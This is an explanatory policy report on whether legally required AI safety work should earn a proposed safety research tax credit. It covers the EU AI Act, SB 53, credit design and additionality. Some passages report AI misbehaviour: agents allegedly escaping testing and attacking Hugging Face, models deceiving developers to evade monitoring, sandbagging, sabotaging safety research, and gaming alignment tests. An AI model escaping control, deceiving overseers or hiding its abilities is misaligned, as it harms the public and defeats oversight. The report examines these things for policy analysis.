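# Should legally required AI safety work earn a safety research tax credit?

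## What is a safety research credit, and why does required work pose a problem?

A safety research credit would reduce a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on AI safety research. This research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, working out how they arrive at their answers, and finding ways to make them behave as their developers intend. Many countries already give tax credits for research in general. Since early 2025, an American advocacy group and two law professors have proposed an additional credit for safety research, aimed mainly at the few companies that build the most capable models.

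Laws now oblige those companies to do some of the same work. The best known are the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Required work is risk assessment, testing, documentation or reporting that a law obliges an AI developer to do, and voluntary research is any safety work beyond that. What counts as required changes as legislatures act. At present it is mostly tests and paperwork, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of computing power for safety research. If a rule like that were binding, research itself would become required work.

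Suppose a law requires an AI developer to test whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer spends $1 million on the test and claims 25% of that, $250,000, as a safety research credit. The test is safety work, but the developer would have run it without the credit because the law required it. The question is whether taxpayers should still cover a quarter of the cost.

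The US Treasury could even end up paying for work that European or Californian legislators required. The American proposals are for a federal credit, but the AI Act is an EU law and SB 53 is a California law.

### Credits and deductions

A company pays tax on its profit, which is roughly its revenue minus its costs. A deduction is a cost that the company may subtract before working out the tax. A credit reduces the tax itself. The US federal corporate rate is 21%, so a $1 million deduction saves a profitable company $210,000, while a $250,000 credit saves it $250,000.

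Companies can generally already deduct the ordinary cost of complying with the law, like wages or rent. The developer in the example therefore gets its $210,000 with or without a safety research credit, and the argument is over the further $250,000 that the credit would add. If Congress allowed both in full, the public would bear 46% of the cost of the test.

Research gets even better tax treatment. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, AI firms can deduct domestic research costs immediately under a provision Congress enacted in July 2025. Before that, they had to spread the costs over five years. They can also claim the general research credit, worth up to 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method. Some safety research presumably earns this credit today, on the same terms as research that makes models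 more powerful.

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests an enhanced deduction, which falls between an ordinary deduction and a credit. The company would deduct a safety researcher's salary as usual, then deduct another 50% of it. On a $200,000 salary, the extra deduction would save the company $21,000 in tax, while a 25% credit would save it $50,000.

### The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation

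*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short March 2025 memo from the technology policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the most specific terms for the credit. The group wanted Congress to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package. Reconciliation is a procedure for fiscal bills. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that it lets tax legislation pass by simple majority, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

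The credit would be 25% of qualifying spending. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on the research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where needed for security) and maintain a public safety framework. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The group cited commercial pressure as its reason for wanting the credit. Its main example was OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its computing power to a new team working on severe risks from AI and disbanded the team less than a year later.

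Eight areas of research would count: security against attack, alignment with human values, robustness and fail-safes, transparency, fairness, data privacy, the ways people and AI systems work together, and "AI Governance". The group defines AI governance as "Development of oversight frameworks and risk management practices." This area overlaps most clearly with required work, because a developer that builds a legally required risk management process has, on any ordinary reading, developed a risk management practice.

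The public framework raises the same problem more sharply. The memo makes it a condition of the credit. It would set out how the developer assesses risk, secures its models, responds to incidents and keeps humans in charge. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, adds that the framework should state what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. SB 53 has since made a similar document, the frontier AI framework, compulsory for large developers. So the same document could be a condition of the credit, a qualifying expense under "AI Governance", and legally required work.

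Haykel's explanation confuses a tax credit with a tax exemption, and the difference affects how much money is at stake. He gives the example of a fictional developer, Matrix, with $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying expenditure. Applying the 25% rate to that expenditure gives $10 million, which Haykel calls "the tax-exempt portion", meaning income on which Matrix would pay no tax. But exempting $10 million from a 21% tax saves only $2.1 million, about 5% of what Matrix spent. A true credit would take the whole $10 million off the tax bill.

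| Treatment of Matrix's $40 million | Calculation | Tax saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary deduction, available already | 21% of $40 million | $8.4 million |
| Haykel's "tax-exempt portion" | 21% of $10 million | $2.1 million |
| Extra 50% deduction, if the spending were all salaries | 21% of $20 million | $4.2 million |
| 25% credit | 25% of $40 million | $10 million |

The exemption looks like loose drafting. Both the memo and Haykel call the measure a 25% tax credit, and Axios reported it that way in March 2025, so the $10 million reading is the natural one. Haykel suggests that a developer that makes a loss and owes no tax could receive the credit as cash from the Treasury (a "refundable" credit) or sell it to another company.

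It is also unclear what the 25% applies to. Haykel says that spending must exceed the previous year's so that the credit brings about new investment "rather than subsidizing existing investments". That sounds like an incremental credit, which applies only to the increase in spending. Yet in the Matrix example the rate applies to all $40 million. If Matrix had spent $35 million the year before, an incremental credit would be worth $1.25 million instead of $10 million. Under either version, a developer whose spending rose only because a new law came into force would meet the requirement to spend more than the year before.

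### Credits where mandates seemed out of reach

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies keep the rewards of power while the public bears the gravest risks. The standard remedy is regulation that makes the companies bear those risks. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel consider such tools "largely unavailable" because American policymakers think they would hold back American firms but not foreign ones. They propose using the tax code to make safety research profitable instead, with a credit for the research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work.

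An earlier draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), also proposed escalating tax penalties for non-compliance. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, says it would reward spending on staff training, alignment research, interpretability, and "adversarial robustness testing", which means attacking a model to find out how it fails. He describes the penalties as falling on companies that do not meet AI safety standards. Under both parts of the proposal, a developer could collect a credit for a test and face a surcharge for failing the standard that the test serves. In Narotzki's account, spending qualifies if the authorities can verify it and it belongs to a recognised safety category, whether or not a law already requires the work.

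In the April essay *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) makes the political argument more bluntly. He writes that mandates have little organised support in Washington, while credits impose no compliance costs and don't require senators to argue for restricting American companies. To the objection that AI companies already have plenty of money, he replies that drug companies were rich too, and that the tax credit for rare-disease drugs worked by changing where they spent their next dollar. A safety research credit would similarly nudge an AI company's research director who is deciding where to assign the next team of engineers.

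That argument is about the marginal dollar, and it fits voluntary research well. It's harder to apply to required work, because the research director can't choose whether to run a compulsory test. The director may still choose how thorough to make the test, so the argument partly applies.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the standard economic case for subsidising exploratory safety research, which is that companies probably do too little of it because it costs a lot up front and other firms can use the results. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) similarly finds, in a mathematical model of one AI provider selling to several competing businesses, that the provider may underinvest in safety because it does not capture all the value its safety work creates for them. In the same model, which covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified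 advice rather than catastrophes, a legal minimum level of safety also raises investment. This suggests that a mandate can itself correct underinvestment, so if a mandate has already brought about a piece of work, the case for subsidising that work needs some further reason.

### A gap in the proposals

Neither Americans for Responsible Innovation's memo nor Haykel's explanation contains a rule on work that the law requires. Arbel's essay comes closest. He expects credits to prepare for mandates, because the research they fund would show regulators what good practice looks like, and regulators could then require it. He does not discuss what should happen to the credit at that point, but if his plan succeeded, the credit would gradually become a payment for obeying the law.

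The omission was easier to excuse in early 2025, when Axios found "virtually no appetite among Republicans" for new AI rules. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress or in draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A mandatory federal regime may not pass, but anyone drafting a credit now has to take the possibility into account.

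No legislature appears to have enacted a tax credit specifically for AI safety research, and no bill for one appears to have reached Congress. The AI tax credits that members of Congress have proposed pay for training workers. ModernAction's page *AI Workforce Training Act* describes a bill with a credit of 30% of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per worker a year, and a draft bill from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) includes a "New Collar Jobs Tax Credit" for cybersecurity education. Bills that do fund safety research use grants, as in H.R. 6402, the subject of Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants*. Most of the recent federal tax ideas that Faivre and Cen collect would instead raise money from AI companies, including Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax on their stock.

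South Korea comes closest to having such a credit. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Expanded AI Tax Benefits... Tax Credits for K-Webtoon Production Costs*, its 2025 tax reform made research on "human-centered AI", which helps people understand how a system reaches its decisions, eligible for a high credit rate. Safety researchers call similar work interpretability. But research on generative AI and autonomous agents also qualifies, so the measure gives companies little reason to shift their spending towards safety.

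### Additionality

Economists judge a subsidy by its additionality, which is how much work it causes that would not otherwise have been done. Suppose a developer would spend $40 million on voluntary research without a credit and $44 million with one, so the credit adds $4 million of research. A 25% credit on the full amount costs the Treasury $11 million, most of it for research the developer would have done anyway. Every research credit has some of this waste, and the credit may still be worthwhile if the extra research is valuable enough.

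The effect of a credit for required work is the difference between what developers would do with the credit and without it, with the law in force in both cases. The weapons test from the start of this section would take place either way. On a strict view, the credit therefore adds no safety and only moves the cost of a company's legal duties onto taxpayers. The opposing view is that a credit could lead developers to meet the same duty earlier or more thoroughly, and that excluding required work withholds support from the precautions legislators thought most important.

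## What safety work do AI laws require, and do developers already do it?

The American laws mostly require large AI developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risks, follow what they wrote, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The EU AI Act also requires them to test their most capable models. The biggest developers did much of this work before any law required it, though not always well. California's attorney general and an outside watchdog now accuse one of them, OpenAI, of serious lapses.

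### The laws and their status

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for these developers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

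The EU AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The general-purpose duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these duties, gained its enforcement powers a year later.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Many of them were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards companies need for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

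Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it applies to American companies that do so.

| Law | Applies from | Threshold | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation |
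| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Depends on what the system is for | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

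An operation is a single calculation by the computers that train the model. The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. California's penalties apply only to large developers. SB 53 requires a smaller company that trains a frontier model to publish a basic report about it, but sets no fine for failing to do so.

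### Risk assessment

SB 53's central requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the statute's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to need precautions, what those precautions are, how it uses outside assessors, and how it stops thieves from copying an unreleased model. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

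SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't cover everyday failures like bias or bad medical advice.

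SB 53 does not specify how good the risk assessment must be. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before they passed the bill, calls it a "very light-touch approach". It says the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could presumably comply easily by writing a vague framework.

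SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own safety policies. Before the law, a developer that ignored its policy mostly risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue it for a civil penalty. The law in effect makes companies' voluntary promises enforceable, but companies still decide what to promise and can change it later.

SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses internally and may never release. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal assessments public, and the committee's analysis lists the change among the late concessions to the bill's opponents.

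In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework much like California's and gives the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

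The duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a developer signs a code. The July 2026 regulation describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". Following an approved code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, although developers may rely on it to show how they meet their duties. Meta therefore has to assess and reduce systemic risk as signatories do, but has to find its own way to show the AI Office that it has done so.

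This makes it unclear which work the law requires. Suppose a developer runs an experiment because the Code recommends it. The law requires an adequate risk assessment, and the experiment is part of one, but a different, cheaper experiment might have satisfied the AI Office.

### Testing

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and then to follow that approach. It doesn't directly require tests for dangerous abilities. So whether California requires the $1 million biological weapons test from the earlier example depends on the developer's own framework. The test is required work if the developer has promised in its framework to run one on every new model, but a developer that has only promised to consider biological risks has much more room to skip it.

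California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares it with SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity measures and a full shutdown capability in place before they began training a model. SB 53 contains none of these requirements, and it also dropped requirements to disclose details of testing.

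The EU does require testing. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate any model with systemic risk using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't mention biological weapons, but signatories to the Code of Practice must assess four kinds of risk in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory that sells its model in Europe would find it very hard to justify skipping the weapons test.

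For the biggest American developers, then, the firmest legal duty to test comes from the EU.

### Documentation and incident reports

SB 53 requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the content is trivial, such as the release date, supported languages and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow their framework. They may put all this in a "system card", the document about a model's abilities and risks that leading developers were already publishing with their releases.

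The EU's AI Act requires more paperwork. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested a model and give other companies enough information to build products on it. They also need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of their training data. Little of the copyright work is safety research under any sensible definition, so most of it would not raise the problem of paying developers for safety work the law already requires.

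AI laws in California, New York and the EU also require incident reports. California gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York will allow 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

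California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers and caused $100 million of damage, its developer wouldn't have to report it as long as nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived the developer in this way.

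### Audits

No American law in force, including SB 53, yet requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but according to the committee's analysis, legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 still requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved with each new model, but a developer could apparently comply by reporting that they were not involved at all.

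The Code of Practice calls for signatories to use independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but this may be a smaller change than it appears, given the White House's December deadline for hiring auditors.

### High-risk systems

The EU's high-risk rules mostly apply to companies other than frontier developers. They cover AI used for purposes such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI used as a safety component in products like toys and medical devices. A frontier developer would face these rules if it sold its own hiring tool, but the typical seller is a specialist software firm or a manufacturer.

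The work they require is also more detailed. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, test the system before sale against measures chosen in advance, and compile technical documentation, including a plan for monitoring the system once customers are using it. Before selling the system, it must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the legal requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this check itself. According to the July 2026 regulation, biometric systems such as facial recognition are currently the only stand-alone use listed in the Act for which outside bodies have a role.

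The postponement changed the dates but not the substance of these duties, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) stresses in advising companies to start work now. A company that follows this advice would be complying early, because the law already exists but the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. If a company puts a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

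### What developers did before the laws

The best evidence that developers already did much of the required work is finding (l) of SB 53, in which the legislature states that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, all before SB 53 was introduced.

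In the same finding, the legislature said that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so it wanted mandatory and standardised reports. Legislators thought they were raising the standard for developers that lagged behind, and don't seem to have thought they were asking the leading ones for anything new. Anthropic supported the bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic would have been unlikely to do that if it had expected SB 53 to force big changes on it.

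Early practice is an imperfect guide to what developers would do without the law, because by 2024 they could see regulation coming. The EU had adopted the AI Act, and California's legislature had passed SB 1047. Companies may have done some of their safety work in that period to prepare for laws, or to show legislators that laws were unnecessary. The earliest frameworks are harder to explain this way, though governments were already pressing companies for voluntary commitments in 2023.

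Some developers also do safety work that no American statute requires. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside those companies would act against their developers' wishes. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it handles this kind of risk, but it doesn't require the developer to let outsiders check.

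The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) describes a costlier measure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. After a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. They may have had lawsuits and new legislation in mind, but SB 53 does not require them to slow down.

### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The first public allegation that a developer had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, barely a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent the models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the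 high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project could not find evidence that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards in fewer circumstances than the group thought.

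This dispute shows how awkward SB 53 is to enforce. The law requires developers to follow a framework they wrote themselves, so a court may have to decide what the developer meant. A vague framework is harder to violate, and OpenAI defended itself by pointing out that its own safety policy was unclear.

The Midas Project made a second, seemingly more straightforward allegation in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and that the group said OpenAI had not published them when it released its Astra models. If that is right, OpenAI failed to meet one of SB 53's most basic requirements, which is to summarise its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. Both allegations come from the same critic, and no court has ruled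 on either.

California is investigating OpenAI over a separate incident. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

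The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous, without their usual safeguards and in a flawed environment, and of ignoring or missing signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

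The statutes named in the complaint's caption are California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. A prosecutor has good reasons to prefer them. A nuisance claim lets the state ask a court to order OpenAI to fix the problem, while SB 53 provides for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The attack also may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53's narrow definition. If the agents hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, it would count only if they had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

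The attack also came from internal testing, where SB 53 requires the least of developers. OpenAI had not released the experimental models it was testing, so it did not have to publish a transparency report. The law required only that OpenAI's framework cover risks from using its models internally and that OpenAI send the state confidential summaries of any assessments it made of those risks.

California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 yet. The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months ago, and it has announced no fines. Outsiders also find it harder to check compliance in the EU than in California, because the fullest risk reports under the Code of Practice go to the AI Office, and signatories have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. The public in California will learn a little more from January 2027,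 when the Office of Emergency Services must begin producing an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

### The quality of risk assessments

A developer can produce every document the law requires and still not know whether its model is safe. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, partly because it has let outsiders examine its work more closely than most competitors have.

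Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes far beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires. The part on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, runs from page 17 to at least page 83. It breaks the argument that the risk is low into a series of claims and defends each one. It also includes a section on the argument's limitations and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

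METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe being low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training reassured them less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

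METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since offered METR much broader access for future reviews.

METR reached similar verdicts on another part of Anthropic's work, its assessment of the risk from AI automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low, and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

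Developers' frameworks typically set thresholds at which extra precautions begin. Under laws like SB 53, a developer that misjudges whether its model has crossed one can break its framework without realising, and the state would struggle to find out.

Readers outside the company would struggle even more. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up, a reasonable worry. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

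Anthropic publishes more than it has to, so the shorter summaries that satisfy the law are probably no more rigorous than its report. Lack of effort is only part of the problem. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to pass those tests. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature. Illinois's auditors could face this problem in 2028. They should be able to check whether a developer followed its framework, but they may not be able to tell whether following it made the model safe.

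### Which duties changed behaviour

The duties to write a framework, assess dangerous abilities before release and publish a system card mostly put into law what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. They probably didn't require more than those companies would have chosen to do anyway. They may well have required more of developers that published less, and California's legislature justified them on that basis.

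The duties to report to government are newer. Before 2026, developers did not have to send California summaries of the risks from their internal models or report critical safety incidents by a deadline. SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the company's response. Some companies already had similar channels, but a legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary practice. However, these duties require only modest amounts of work, most of it administrative.

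In response to the new laws, Anthropic now has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, complains that the compliance document is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. Amodei's reply, as summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that the company needs the flexibility. If Calvin is right, the law gave Anthropic a reason to separate its legal obligations from its aspirations, and the most ambitious parts of its safety work remain voluntary.

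SB 53's biggest effect is probably that developers can now face legal consequences for breaking their safety promises. Under the old voluntary system, the Midas Project could have criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could not have accused the company of violating a safety law. OpenAI had voluntarily published its safety framework years earlier, but SB 53 made following it a legal duty. The allegations suggest that developers can't be relied on to follow their frameworks without that duty.

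The effect of the EU's testing duty is harder to judge because there is little public evidence. The leading developers were already attacking their own models to find weaknesses, though Article 55 may have made them do so more systematically. Illinois's audits and the EU's high-risk rules have changed little so far because neither applies yet. The high-risk rules could require the most new work, because they cover thousands of ordinary software firms and manufacturers that never had a frontier AI framework or a safety team.

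## Would paying for required work add any safety?

A credit for required work adds no safety if the law already determines how much of the work companies do. Suppose a developer would choose to run 100 tests on each new model, but a law requires 150. This requirement is binding, meaning that it exceeds what the developer would do without the law. A 25% credit makes testing cheaper, so the developer might choose 115 tests if it were free to decide, but it must still run 150 to obey the law. Taxpayers cover a quarter of the bill for the same number of tests, much as they did when American fuel companies collected a tax credit for blending ethanol that the law required them to blend.

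In Tsoy's model of AI safety investment, a legal minimum below what businesses already choose has no effect, while a higher one determines how much they invest. A subsidy raises the amount of safety training data a business would choose for itself, so it adds safety only if that amount then exceeds the legal minimum. If doubling the data halves the accident rate, Tsoy's formula implies that a 25% cut in the cost of data raises the chosen amount by about 15%. The subsidy therefore makes no difference if the law requires 50% more data than an unsubsidised business would choose, but if the law requires only 10% more, the subsidised business uses about 5% more than the legal minimum.

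Some of SB 53's requirements probably don't change what the leading developers do, because they were already publishing frameworks and testing models before the law. A credit could still lead such a developer to do more. If it already runs 200 tests when the law requires 150, a discount on the 201st may persuade it to run that one. But a discount on the first 150 makes no difference, since the developer would have run them anyway.

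### The cost of including required work

Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on required work and $60 million on voluntary research. Congress offers a 25% credit, the rate that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. Suppose also that the developer spends 1% more on voluntary research for each 1% fall in its price. The credit cuts that price by 25%, so voluntary spending rises by $15 million, to $75 million, while spending on required work stays at $40 million.

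If only voluntary research qualifies, the credit costs 25% of $75 million, or $18.75 million, and brings $15 million of extra research, about $0.80 per public dollar. If required work also qualifies, the credit costs 25% of $115 million, or $28.75 million. The developer receives $10 million more but still does only $15 million of extra research, so the return falls to $0.52 per public dollar.

The 1% response is an assumption, and the returns depend heavily on it:

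| Rise in voluntary spending for each 1% fall in price | Extra research | Return per public dollar, voluntary research only | Return per public dollar, required work included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5% | $7.5 million | $0.44 | $0.28 |
| 1% | $15 million | $0.80 | $0.52 |
| 2% | $30 million | $1.33 | $0.92 |
| 4% | $60 million | $2.00 | $1.50 |

These figures leave out the ordinary deduction, which the developer gets either way. However the developer responds, including required work in the credit costs another $10 million for the same amount of research.

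A credit can be worthwhile even if its return is below $1. Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, give the example of a $10 project that is worth $4 to the company and $20 to society. The government should be willing to put in the missing $6, even though it gets only $4 of private money in return. By the same reasoning, a credit for voluntary safety research could be good value at $0.80 if other companies and the public gain enough from the research. But this reasoning can't justify the additional $10 million, because that money produces no extra research.

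### How companies respond to research credits

Nobody has measured how safety research responds to a credit, because no country has had a credit specifically for it. The closest evidence comes from credits for research in general. Economists usually report the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in research spending for each 1% change in its cost. The table's left-hand column lists these elasticities.

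Rao and Simcoe cite two literature reviews that put it at roughly 1, as in the worked example. Individual studies range from 0.4 for French companies to 4.1 for small British ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), older estimates were around 1 and recent ones range from 2 to 4. At 4, even the credit that includes required work would bring in $1.50 of research per public dollar.

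The high estimates mostly don't apply to companies like OpenAI or Google. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) combined survey and tax data from 19 OECD countries for 2000 to 2021 to find out why studies of individual firms showed much bigger effects than studies of whole economies. The gap arose partly because many companies never claimed the relief, and otherwise because most firms are small, while large firms do most of the research and collect most of the relief. The elasticity was above 1.5 for small and medium firms that did relatively little research, and essentially zero for large, research-intensive firms.

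Overall, Appelt and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.5 and about 60 cents of extra research for each dollar of relief. (They calculate the return a little differently from the table, which gives 44 cents for the same elasticity.)

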